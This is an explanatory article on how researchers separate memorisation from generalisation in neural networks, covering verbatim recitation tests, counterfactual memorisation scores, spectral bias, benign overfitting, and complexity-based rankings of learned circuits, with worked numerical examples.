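# Separating general patterns from specific facts in what neural networks learn

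## What it means for a model to memorise or to generalise

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written instructions. It memorises when it stores information about particular training examples that does not follow from patterns shared with other examples. It generalises when it uses patterns that many examples share to respond correctly to inputs that were not in the training data. The network stores both the specific information and the shared patterns in the same set of numbers, and an output does not show which of them produced it.

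A user types the opening lines of a common open-source software licence, and a language model reproduces the rest word for word. The user types "The capital of France is", and the model adds "Paris". The user types 48,317 + 26,954, a sum that appears nowhere in the training text, and the model outputs 75,271.

The licence is a plain case of memorisation, because no knowledge of law or English would lead a writer to exactly those words in that order. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared four sizes of one model family in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. The passages that every size could reproduce were mostly unusual texts, such as code snippets, or heavily duplicated ones, such as open-source licences.

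The sum is different, because there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. A model that adds nearly all of them correctly is unlikely to be looking up each answer. It may be computing the answers, but it could also be assembling them from memorised pieces. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether the language model it studied remembers arithmetic problems or works them out with narrowly specialised machinery.

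Recalling that Paris is the capital of France involves both memorisation and generalisation. Nothing about the word "France" implies "Paris", so the model has to store the pairing. But the same model can also complete "France's capital city is called", or answer the same question in German. Merullo and colleagues use this example, and count the fact as memorised because it is a specific piece of information and as general because it is not tied to one wording. Closed-book fact recall means that a model answers a factual question from its weights alone, with no source text in the prompt.

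### The parts of a network, and two tools from mathematics

A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Some layers move information between positions in the text. The others, called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, work on each position separately. They multiply its activations by a table of weights, apply a simple non-linear function, and multiply the result by another table of weights.

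The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a language model, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Training by gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

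A table of weights is a matrix, and a matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Most lists come out pointing in a new direction. An eigenvector is a list that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. It leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Sorting the eigenvectors by eigenvalue gives a spectrum, a term used here for any set of components sorted by a number attached to each.

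The Fourier transform also produces a spectrum, by rewriting a list of numbers as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. For example, the list (5, 3, 1, 3) is its average, 3, plus twice the slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0). Changing the first entry to 9 raises the average to 4 and the slow wave's strength from 2 to 4, and adds the fastest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), with strength 1. A smooth pattern needs few waves, but one isolated exception changes the strengths of both slow and fast waves.

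### Recitation

Recitation means reproducing a passage of training text word for word when given its beginning. To test for it, a researcher splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it outputs the exact suffix. The definition that Carlini and colleagues use assumes greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. In their example, the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given "My phone number is" and its most likely output is "555-6789", then the number is extractable with four words of context. Their experiments used suffixes of 50 tokens, about 25 words.

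Exact match is a brittle criterion, since a model can give a suffix a high probability and still diverge at one token. Some researchers therefore score the suffix's probability instead. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) treats a 32-token suffix as exposed when the natural logarithm of its probability is above −16. This threshold corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.61 per token, or about one in nine million for the whole suffix. It is generous, because random sampling from the model would rarely produce a suffix near the threshold.

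The test misses some memorised text. On a sample weighted towards duplicated text, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of passages from a model with six billion weights when the prefix had 50 tokens, and 65% when it had 450. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that a longer prefix extracts more only where there is more memorised text to uncover, so a long prefix is not enough by itself to extract any given suffix.

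It also catches things that it should not. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different dataset, and GPT-2 still completed about 6% of the passages correctly, against 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. The 6% were largely number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, which any competent model can continue. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, call this reconstruction, and note that a model can perfectly reproduce such a sequence without ever having trained on it. (They also keep "recitation" for passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, a narrower use of the word than the one here.)

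### Counterfactual memorisation

The GPT-2 comparison points to a better question than whether the output matches: would the model have got this right without the example? Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a formula for it:

score = P(correct on the example, when trained with it) − P(correct on the example, when trained without it)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the random starting values of the weights. Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks on a photo collection that includes one odd picture, a penguin seen from behind, and 95 of them label it correctly. She trains another 100 on the same collection without that picture, and 20 label it correctly. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so most of the networks' success on that picture depends on having trained on it. For an ordinary penguin photo among hundreds like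 it, the two figures might be 0.96 and 0.95. The score is then only 0.01, because the networks can learn the same thing from the other photos.

A score near zero doesn't prove that the model has learned a rule, because the score only measures whether one example was indispensable. The software licence would probably score near zero even though the model recites it perfectly, because thousands of copies remain after the researcher removes one. The Paris example would probably score near zero too.

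Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted this behaviour because they aimed to filter out stock phrases and public knowledge. They replaced "correct" with the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. An unusual news text in all capitals scored about 0.65, while a templated article about stock options, which had near-duplicates in the dataset, scored about 0.036.

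The drawback of this method is the amount of training it requires. Feldman and Zhang estimate that, for a dataset of 50,000 examples, leaving out each one in turn would take millions of training runs. They instead train a few thousand networks on random subsets, so that every network counts as "with" for the examples in its subset and "without" for all the others. Zhang and colleagues used only 400 small language models per dataset. Carlini and colleagues judged even that much retraining impractical for large language models, which is why the prefix-and-suffix test remains common.

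Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model may have to memorise rare cases to reach the best accuracy, so a high memorisation score is not necessarily a fault.

### Planted noise and clock arithmetic

With real data, nobody knows for certain which items a model could have worked out without memorising them. Experimenters therefore give some training examples random labels, or use random inputs, so that the network can only memorise them. Merullo and colleagues, for instance, assigned random labels to 10% of the training images for an image classifier. The experimenter knows which images have random labels, and if the network reliably returns the assigned label for one of them, it has stored that pairing.

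Neural networks can memorise specific facts and also learn general patterns. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains why this was puzzling. Classical theory gave no reason to expect a model that can memorise arbitrary data to generalise, yet image networks that could fit entirely random labels also did well on new images. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) also use random labels in the mathematical model they present in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Coin flips determine a fraction of the training labels, which stand in for facts like the capital of France. A fixed rule generates the rest, and the learner is not told which are which. The evaluator then measures errors on the coin-flip examples separately from errors on new inputs. A network with enough spare capacity can do well on both.

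Modular addition supplies what planted noise lacks, a task whose rule the experimenter knows completely. It is the arithmetic of a clock face: add two whole numbers smaller than some number p, and subtract p if the total reaches p. With p = 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. That gives only 144 possible questions. A researcher might train on 100 and hold back 44. A network that has merely stored its 100 answers should get about one in twelve of the others right, by luck, while a network that gets all 44 right has found the rule or something equivalent to it. (The researcher has to watch for pairs like 5 + 9 and 9 + 5, where one gives the other away.)

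Waves suit this task because a wave that repeats every 12 hours has the same height at 14 as at 2, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 12. Researchers can also combine the two methods by mixing wrong answers into the addition table.

### Why separate them, and three views on whether one can

Much of the work on recitation cites privacy and copyright as motivation. A company whose model can output somebody's phone number, or pages of a novel, would like to delete that text and keep everything else.

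Distinguishing memorisation from generalisation also matters for interpreting benchmark scores. When test questions leak into training data, a good score may reflect recall of those questions. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists this contamination among the basic problems in the theory of language models. More speculatively, if stored trivia occupied its own weights, an engineer could remove those weights and keep a small model that reasons and looks up facts.

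Researchers disagree about how a network's weights hold rules and stored items. On the separable view, the two lie in different parts of the network, or at least in different directions among its weights, so removing one should leave the other roughly intact. On the continuum view, there is no sharp boundary between them. Merullo and colleagues place recitation at one end and logical reasoning at the other, with facts and arithmetic in between, so an edit that targets recitation should damage tasks by degrees. Their results partly support both views, since their edit to the open language model OLMo-2 removed most recitation and left logical reasoning largely unharmed.

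The entangled view offers the least hope of deleting memorised text. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) proposes that a model rebuilds a memorised passage from features it learned for language in general. If so, there would be no separate store to remove, and suppressing the passage would reduce the model's general ability.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found support for this in small models. In one setting, they repeated 100 children's stories 128 times in the training data. In a second, they attached random strings of tokens to 100 stories and repeated those. Removing the memorised text afterwards did more damage to the model in the first setting. This is a problem for studying memorisation with planted noise, because random content may be easier to remove without harming the model than ordinary text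 is.

But Ghosal and colleagues also changed the training procedure so that each repeated text activated its own reserved set of neurons. Switching those neurons off after training closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen text, and the model did as well on validation text as one trained in the ordinary way. Entanglement may therefore result from the usual way of training rather than being inevitable.

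## Broad and fine components of a learned function

One can start separating rules from stored items by studying the function a network computes, meaning its map from every possible input to an output, before studying its weights. Any such function is a sum of components, some of which change slowly as the input changes and some rapidly. A network that predicts electricity demand from the time of day might have a slow component that rises in the morning and falls at night, plus rapid components that bend the curve through one odd reading at 3:40. The slow component helps predict demand at new times, while the rapid ones only fit the odd reading. If every network worked this way, a researcher could separate generalisation from memorisation by sorting components by frequency, or how rapidly they change. The evidence on this idea is mostly mathematical theory, most of it about models far simpler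 than a language model.

The idea spread after experiments in 2018 and 2019. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, whose frequencies ranged from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network matched the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. They called this tendency spectral bias, and other researchers call it the frequency principle. *Overview frequency principle/spectral bias in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Luo, 2022) illustrates it with the target sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), whose three waves a network learns in that order.

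To test whether this protects a network from noise, Rahaman and colleagues added waves to the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. High-frequency waves hardly affected the network's best score on clean labels, because it learned the digits before it began to fit the noise, but low-frequency waves did lasting damage. The experimenters chose the frequency of the noise, and real labelling mistakes need not be high-frequency.

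### Why gradient descent fits some components first

The explanation is clearest for a linear model, whose output is a sum of fixed functions, or modes. Training changes only how much of each mode goes into the sum. Suppose that the product of any two different modes averages to zero over the data. The strength of mode i in the output is √λ_i × w_i, where √λ_i is a fixed factor and w_i is an adjustable weight. The error e_i is the difference between this strength and the mode's strength in the target. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

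The gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is √λ_i × e_i. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent therefore changes w_i by −η√λ_i e_i. The output contains w_i multiplied by √λ_i, so the step changes the error by −ηλ_i e_i, which leaves (1 − ηλ_i) of it. After t steps (1 − ηλ_i)^t is left, and for many small steps this is very nearly

error left in mode i = exp(−ηλ_i t) × error at the start.

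With η = 0.01 and t = 500, a mode with λ = 1 has about exp(−5) of its error left, or 0.7%. A mode with λ = 0.01 has exp(−0.05) left, about 95%, and would need a hundred times as much training to reach 0.7%.

The numbers λ_i are the eigenvalues of the model's kernel, a function that measures, for any two inputs, how strongly training on one changes the output at the other. The modes are the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are analogous to a matrix's eigenvectors. This analysis applies to extremely wide neural networks because, with suitable random starting weights, they train almost exactly like a linear model with a fixed kernel (the "neural tangent kernel"). When the inputs lie evenly on a sphere, the slowly varying modes of such a kernel tend to have larger eigenvalues, which causes spectral bias.

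A similar argument explains why a network tends to learn shared patterns before it memorises random labels. According to *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, in simple linear networks a signal that many examples share is concentrated in a few modes, while random labels spread the same total signal over many modes, each of which the network learns more slowly.

The derivation doesn't involve frequency, though. The model learns components with larger eigenvalues faster, so it learns slow waves first only when they have the larger eigenvalues. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, work out when that happens for models built from a fixed, finite set of functions. Their simplest counterexample is a model made of sine and cosine waves scaled to equal size. Every wave then has the eigenvalue 1, and at a learning rate of 0.01 each error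 shrinks by 1% per step. After 100 steps the model has learned about 63% of every wave, regardless of frequency. If the fast waves are scaled down, the model learns the slow waves first again.

Wang and Gu also distinguish two reasons why a fast wave may be weak in a model's output. The model may still be learning it, or its fixed functions may be unable to represent it, in which case further training will not help. In their analysis, training directly reduces the error at a given frequency at a rate equal to the share of that wave the model can represent, multiplied by the average eigenvalue of the representable part. A low rate could come from either factor, and the two were hard to separate in the 2019 experiments on neural networks.

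Wang and Gu prove conditions that guarantee which of two frequencies a model learns first. They tested 32 frequencies on a model made of 64 polynomials, training on each frequency separately. The guarantee applied to 206 of the 496 pairs, and the lower frequency came first in all 206. The other pairs may well follow the same order, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The frequency principle therefore looks like a common result with stated conditions rather than a law. The proofs cover only models whose features stay fixed during training, whereas ordinary networks change their features as they train.

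### What a model can learn from limited data

The exponential formula covers the effect of training time, and limited data has an effect of its own. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, study kernel regression, which fits a linear model of the kind above to a finite number of examples. On average, the share of mode i that the model learns is

learnability of mode i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ),

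where κ acts as a threshold. With κ = 0.01, the model learns 99% of a mode with λ = 1 and only 9% of a mode with λ = 0.001.

The amount of training data determines κ. If the model is free to fit its training data exactly, the learnabilities of all the modes add up to the number of training examples. Each new example therefore adds one unit of learnability, spread across the modes, and lowers κ. When κ reaches 0.0001, the model learns 91% of the mode with λ = 0.001. For a given number of examples, a larger eigenvalue for one mode leaves less learnability for the others.

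Simon and colleagues treat stopping training early as roughly equivalent to a penalty on large weights, which also raises κ. Early in training, the threshold depends on training time, and the errors on training examples and new inputs fall together. Later it depends on the data, and the model fits its training examples ever more closely but improves little on new inputs. This matches a pattern other researchers had found in image networks.

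Some of the derivation is not rigorous, but the predictions agreed well with kernel regression and with trained networks on artificial tasks and two-class image problems. In one comparison, the agreement held even for networks only 20 neurons wide.

A mode's learnability rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its eigenvalue λ passes κ, and a mode with λ = κ is half learned. Researchers who separate "pattern" from "noise" in this spectrum therefore have to choose where to draw the line, which fits the continuum view better than the separable one. In the formula for average test error, any part of the target in modes with learnability near zero has the same effect as random noise. A perfectly regular pattern can therefore act as noise for a particular model, and if the model fits the training examples anyway, it has to do so case by case.

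### Fitting noise without much harm

A model that fits noisy training labels exactly has memorised the noise. If it still predicts new inputs well, the overfitting is called benign. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives exact conditions for this in the simple case of linear regression.

Their model predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features. It has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Let λ_1, λ_2 and so on be the variances in the different directions, from largest to smallest. Bartlett and colleagues define two "effective ranks":

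r_k = (sum of λ_i for i > k) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of λ_i for i > k)² / (sum of λ_i² for i > k)

Both r_k and R_k count the directions that remain after the strongest k, giving less weight to the weaker ones. If 500 directions of equal variance remain, both are 500. Let n be the number of training examples, and let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Overfitting is benign if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_(k*) all shrink to zero as n grows. This means that the ratio of the total variance to the largest variance must be small compared with n, as must the number of strong directions, and there must be far more than n weak directions.

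Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1 each, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.00001 each. Then r_0 is 11, k* is 10 and R_(k*) is 100,000, so the three ratios are all about 1%. For a target that is pure noise, the formulas of Simon and colleagues give a test error only 2% above the unavoidable minimum, even though the model fits all 1,000 noisy labels. If the same total variance is instead shared by 1,100 weak directions, the model still fits every label, but its test error is about ten times the minimum. In the benign case, the fit spreads the noise over so many directions that its effects on a new input mostly cancel.

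These conditions are hard to meet. If the pattern of variances stays fixed as data accumulate, and the variances fall off like a power of k with a logarithmic correction, then only 1/k with a sufficiently strong correction is benign. Variances that fall like 1/k² shrink too fast. Many more patterns are benign when the data have a finite number of dimensions that grows faster than n.

The result also assumes that the true relationship is linear apart from noise. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) argues that without this assumption, benign overfitting generally does not occur, even with an ideal pattern of variances. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) says that other settings are far less well understood, including choosing between two classes, which seems a small step from predicting numbers.

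In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) describe the fitted function more visually, as a smooth curve plus a narrow spike at each noisy point. They construct it by adding two kernels, a smooth one and a very narrow one multiplied by a small number ρ. The narrow kernel is 1 when two inputs coincide and almost 0 otherwise, so among the training points it adds ρ to each point's similarity with itself and changes almost nothing else. This is mathematically the same as penalising large weights, so the smooth part does not fit every label exactly, and the spikes make up the difference. If the true value at some point is 0.5, the noisy label is 0.9 and the smooth part passes through 0.52, the spike is 0.38 high. At a new input a short distance away, the spike has almost no effect, so the prediction is close to the value of the smooth part.

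Ordinary networks do not produce such clean spikes by default. Haas and colleagues prove that when the number of input dimensions is fixed, a function that fits the noise without being much rougher than the kernel's minimum-norm fit has an excess error that does not shrink to zero, however much data it is trained on. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks with the standard ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In these networks, a wrong label also affects predictions for nearby inputs.

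They then added a tiny, very fast sine wave to the ReLU function and trained a network with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. The network fitted every point and came close to the best possible error on new ones. Because the new activation is a sum of two terms, the trained network is a sum of two functions, which the researchers could examine separately. When they removed the sine term and left the weights unchanged, the remaining function followed the signal, while the sine term alone produced the spikes.

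Removing one term cleanly separated the rule from the stored noise, but the designers had built this separation into the network. The task was tiny, the network was close to the fixed-kernel regime, and Haas and colleagues say it remains unclear how to design such activations for more complex networks and data. For ordinary wide ReLU networks on low-dimensional data, their theory gives some support to the entangled view.

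### Where the frequency analogy fails

Rahaman and colleagues note that independent random noise has, on average, the same strength at every frequency, so filtering out high frequencies removes only part of it. For example, suppose an error changes the first entry of the list (5, 3, 1, 3) from the previous section to 9. Removing the fastest wave gives (8, 4, 0, 4). The first entry is now off by 3 instead of 4, but the other three entries, which were correct, are each off by 1. The method improves with more points. Keeping the slowest 10 of 1,000 components keeps only about 1% of the noise, so the filter works well if the pattern fits into those 10.

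Some rules do not fit into the slow components at all. Parity is the rule that outputs 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For three bits the whole table is:

| Input | Parity | Input | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 101 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 110 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 111 | 1 |

Changing any single bit of a three-bit input changes its parity, so no function on three bits varies faster. Suppose a model has seen every input except 111. The three closest inputs, 011, 101 and 110, all have parity 0. A model that prefers smooth functions will guess 0 for 111, but the correct answer is 1. Such a model will guess wrong whichever input is left out.

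The Fourier components for bit strings are parities of subsets of the bits, and a component's frequency is the number of bits in its subset. Three bits have eight subsets, including the empty one, which gives a constant. Apart from that constant, three-bit parity consists of a single component with the highest frequency, 3. A function that is 1 for the input 111 and 0 for every other input, which is a fair model of one memorised exception, contains all eight components in equal strength. A filter that removed the highest-frequency component would therefore remove the parity rule but keep seven of the exception's eight equal components.

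Simon and colleagues show that models using any of a large family of kernels, including those of wide, fully connected networks, need a great many examples to learn parity. If the two answers are coded as +1 and −1, always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 1. For 21 bits, such a model needs at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs, to bring the error below 0.25. Yet parity can be written in one line, as the product of all the bits when they are also coded as +1 and −1. A linear model that had this product among its fixed functions, with a large eigenvalue, would learn parity almost at once.

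Language raises a more basic difficulty, because text has no obvious axis along which to measure frequency. Even for images, Xu and colleagues warn against confusing the frequency of a picture, where a sharp edge counts as high, with the frequency of the function that classifies it, which depends on how quickly the output changes when a pixel's brightness changes. Spectral bias concerns only the function's frequency, which is impossible to compute in full. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so checking just two frequencies per pixel would mean evaluating 2^784 combinations, or about 10^236. Researchers therefore measure frequency along one chosen direction, such as the one in which the images vary most.

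A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word like "Paris" has no equivalent small change. A tokeniser assigns each token a number, but the numbers are arbitrary, so shuffling them would change any spectrum computed from them without changing anything about the language. One could instead measure how fast a model's output varies with its internal activations, but the result would depend on the model and the layer.

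With text, "frequency" can also mean how often something occurs in the training data, and the two meanings can conflict. If a model stores many unrelated items, each with its own weight, training on one has no effect on the others. Mode i is then item i, and its eigenvalue is the item's share of the training data. If a software licence makes up 1% of the data and a phone number 0.001%, then with η = 1 and t = 500 the model has 0.7% of its error left on the licence and 99.5% on the phone number. Both are pure memorisation, but the licence is near the top of the spectrum, where the analogy would place a general rule.

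### Choosing components that fit the data and the model

Parity and the repeated licence suggest that, for the analogy to be usable, the components must depend on both the model and the data. They must depend on the model because the same rule can be almost unlearnable with one set of functions and trivial with another, and on the data because repeating an item raises its eigenvalue. Waves over the raw input generally meet neither requirement, though they happen to suit clock arithmetic because its rule is naturally expressed in waves. Wang and Gu point out that Fourier modes are usually not the model's own modes, so an error at one frequency spills into others during training.

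Kernel eigenfunctions come closer to separating broad components from fine ones. In a follow-up to their MNIST test, Rahaman and colleagues ordered the eigenfunctions of a standard kernel on the digit images and treated position in that order as a generalised frequency. The network's error against the true labels was lowest after about 200 training steps, and it then fit the noise in the later eigenfunctions. They computed the kernel from the images alone, independently of the network they were training. The network's own kernel would be a better choice, but it can change during training unless the network is in the very wide limit.

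For language models, researchers have looked for substitutes in the eigenvectors of loss curvature and in modes of the text distribution. Any such ordering ranks components by how easily the model learns them or how much they affect the loss. As the licence example shows, this is different from ranking them by generality, so an experimenter still has to check what the low-ranked components contain, for example by planting noise and seeing which components it ends up in.

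## Ranking learned circuits by cost and benefit

One can rank the pieces of what a model has learned by comparing how much information each takes to store with how much it improves predictions, rather than by how easily the model learns it. This might separate cases that a test set cannot. For example, the rule for regular French verbs and the forms of an irregular verb both help on new text, because common irregular verbs appear in both training and test text, but the rule covers far more cases for its length. Work on this ranking is mostly theoretical, with a few proposed measurements.

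### A rule plus a list of exceptions

Suppose someone wants to send the complete addition table for a clock with 113 hours. The table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂(113) ≈ 6.8 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. They could instead send the rule "(a+b)%113", where "%" means the remainder after division. At eight bits per character, the rule takes 72 bits.

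Now suppose 1,000 randomly chosen entries contain random wrong answers. The sender can still use the rule by adding a list of exceptions. Each exception takes 13.6 bits to identify the entry and 6.8 bits to give its value, or about 20 bits. The rule and the list together take about 20,500 bits, less than a quarter of what the full table takes.

This is a two-part code. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the general form, in which the best model H for some data is the one that minimises

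total length = L(H) − log₂ P(data | H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The other term is the number of bits needed to describe the data with the model's help, which equals the model's total loss on the data, in bits. A more complicated model is worth using only if it lowers the total loss by more bits than it adds to L(H).

The result depends on the code, and so does the number of exceptions a rule can have and still be worth storing. The list above wastes space by recording the order of the exceptions, which carries no information. A code that leaves the order out saves about 8,500 bits and brings the total down to about 12,000. With the original list, the full table is shorter than the rule and its exceptions once the rule gets about 4,250 entries wrong, a third of the total. With the better code, the rule still saves about 2,800 bits over the table when it gets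 nine-tenths of the entries wrong. No general procedure exists for finding the shortest description of a given set of data.

### Cost and gain for each circuit

A network probably contains more than one rule and one list. In a series of essays on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Dmitry Vaintrob applied the same trade-off to each of a network's circuits, the parts of its computation that each do one identifiable job. In his simplified account, a circuit has a complexity, measured in bits, and a gain, measured in log odds.

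The odds that an answer is correct are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. If circuits contribute independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds, so their gains add on a logarithmic scale. With base 2 logarithms, a gain of 1 doubles the odds. A circuit's learning coefficient is its complexity in bits divided by its gain, so more efficient circuits have lower coefficients.

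Here are three hypothetical circuits for a program that completes French sentences, with gains averaged over all its predictions. The circuit for the quotation raises the log odds by 10 where the quotation occurs, but that is only one prediction in a thousand, so its average gain is 0.01.

| Circuit | Complexity (bits) | Gain | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for regular verbs | 600 | 2.0 | 300 |
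| Table of irregular verbs | 400 | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| One memorised quotation | 50 | 0.01 | 5,000 |

A programmer who accepts up to 500 bits per unit of gain would include only the regular rule. At 2,000 bits per unit she would add the irregular verbs, and at 10,000 she would also add the quotation. The three versions take 600, 1,000 and 1,050 bits. If the program starts from even odds and every prediction gets the average gain, they are right 80%, 84.1% and 84.2% of the time.

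The rate-distortion curve, a term from information theory, plots the smallest complexity that achieves each level of error. It is flat where large errors are allowed and gets steeper as the allowed error shrinks, because the programmer adds the most efficient circuits first. If error is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the steepness at any point is roughly the learning coefficient of the next circuit. Vaintrob calls this order a spectrum from generalisation to memorisation. The regular rule is at one end, the quotation is at the other, and the irregular verbs are in between. This puts the continuum view in a form that could in principle be measured.

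The order is exact only when the programmer decides how many bits a unit of gain is worth. If she has a fixed limit of 450 bits instead, the regular rule doesn't fit, and the best choice is the irregular verbs plus the quotation. Vaintrob also points out that for memorised items, adding up gains is only an approximation, and a fair one only for the first few.

The size of the training set limits which patterns can appear in the spectrum. With a million training examples, a network can always memorise one of them, which adds roughly one unit of complexity and improves the average by about a millionth. Suppose a real pattern adds 50 units and helps with only 20 of the examples. Memorising those 20 separately adds only about 20 units, so the pattern would not appear on a curve measured from this training set, even though it is general. With ten times as much data, the same pattern would help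 with about 200 examples, and learning it would add less complexity than memorising them.

### From program length to weights

Vaintrob measures a job's complexity by how rarely random weights do it well enough. If one in 1,024 random settings of the weights succeeds, the job's complexity is log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. Counting the characters of a program doesn't work here because a network's weights are continuous numbers.

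Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many settings of the weights give the same output, uses this idea to define a learning coefficient for a whole network. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, state the definition. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near the trained network whose loss is less than ε above the trained network's own. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Taking logarithms gives

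complexity = −log₂ V(ε) ≈ λ × log₂(1/ε),

so each halving of the permitted error costs another λ bits.

For example, in a model with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the weight settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight has no effect, so those settings form a strip of width 2√ε and λ is 1/2. When every weight matters separately, λ is half the number of weights, but in a neural network it can be smaller.

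### Measuring the spectrum by adding noise

Vaintrob's proposed measurement, which he calls tempering, would find the spectrum in a trained network without first identifying the circuits. *Memorization-generalization in practice*, an essay in the series, describes the procedure. A sampling program starts from the trained weights and changes them in many small steps, each combining gradient descent with random noise. The temperature controls how much the sampler lets the loss increase. As the temperature rises, the noise should destroy the least efficient circuits first, because they depend on many precisely set weights and removing them adds little to the loss.

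At each temperature, the experimenter estimates the learning coefficient from the average loss of the sampled networks. The formula that Chen and Murfet give is

estimate = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network),

where n is the number of examples and β is the inverse of the temperature. Suppose that the loss curves upwards like a bowl in 60 directions and is flat in all the others. Each of the 60 directions then adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss. With nβ = 10 the loss rises by 3, with nβ = 100 it rises by 0.3, and the estimate is 30 in both cases.

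The essay predicts that in simple networks, a graph of the estimate against the logarithm of the temperature will show flat stretches separated by jumps. For the three invented circuits, the estimate would start near 5,000, drop to 1,000 when the quotation circuit disappears, and drop to 300 when the irregular-verb circuit disappears too. The length of each stretch should reflect the total gain of the circuits at that level, so the stretch at 300 would be five times as long as the one at 1,000, and the one at 5,000 would be hard to see. The essay also predicts that if a research finding about how a network works depends on a particular circuit, it should stop holding at the temperature where that circuit disappears.

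A reader commented that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which cannot change the learning coefficient. This is correct for the coefficient as defined, because the definition concerns vanishingly small errors. But an estimate made at a particular temperature reflects errors of a particular size. For example, if a single weight w has the loss w² + 100w⁴, the first term is larger when |w| is below 0.1 and the second is larger when |w| is above it. The estimate is about 0.5 when nβ is 10,000 and about 0.25 when nβ is 0.01, although the exact coefficient is 0.5 in both cases. Tempering therefore measures a real property of the network at one scale of error, but calling all these values "the learning coefficient" can be confusing.

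For modular addition, Vaintrob roughly estimates, ignoring constant factors, that memorising one of the p² answers costs about one unit and improves the average log odds by 1/p². A circuit that computes the sum costs about p units and improves the log odds of every answer by about one. For p = 113, the learning coefficients are therefore about 12,769 for memorised answers and 113 for the general circuit. Vaintrob reports that experiments he ran with Nina Panickssery fitted these ratios surprisingly well. He also cites supporting experiments on linear regression, but knew of no measurements for his other examples when he wrote.

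He lists several limitations himself:

- Tempering recovers only the ratio of complexity to gain. A circuit with a complexity of 600 and a gain of 2 looks the same as one with a complexity of 300 and a gain of 1.
- Real circuits depend on each other, and each can store its numbers more or less precisely, so each covers a small range of learning coefficients.
- In physics, different forces matter at temperatures many orders of magnitude apart. He doubts that circuits in a network are separated so clearly, and expects noise to switch many of them off only partially.
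- The order in which a network learns its circuits is not the order of their efficiency.

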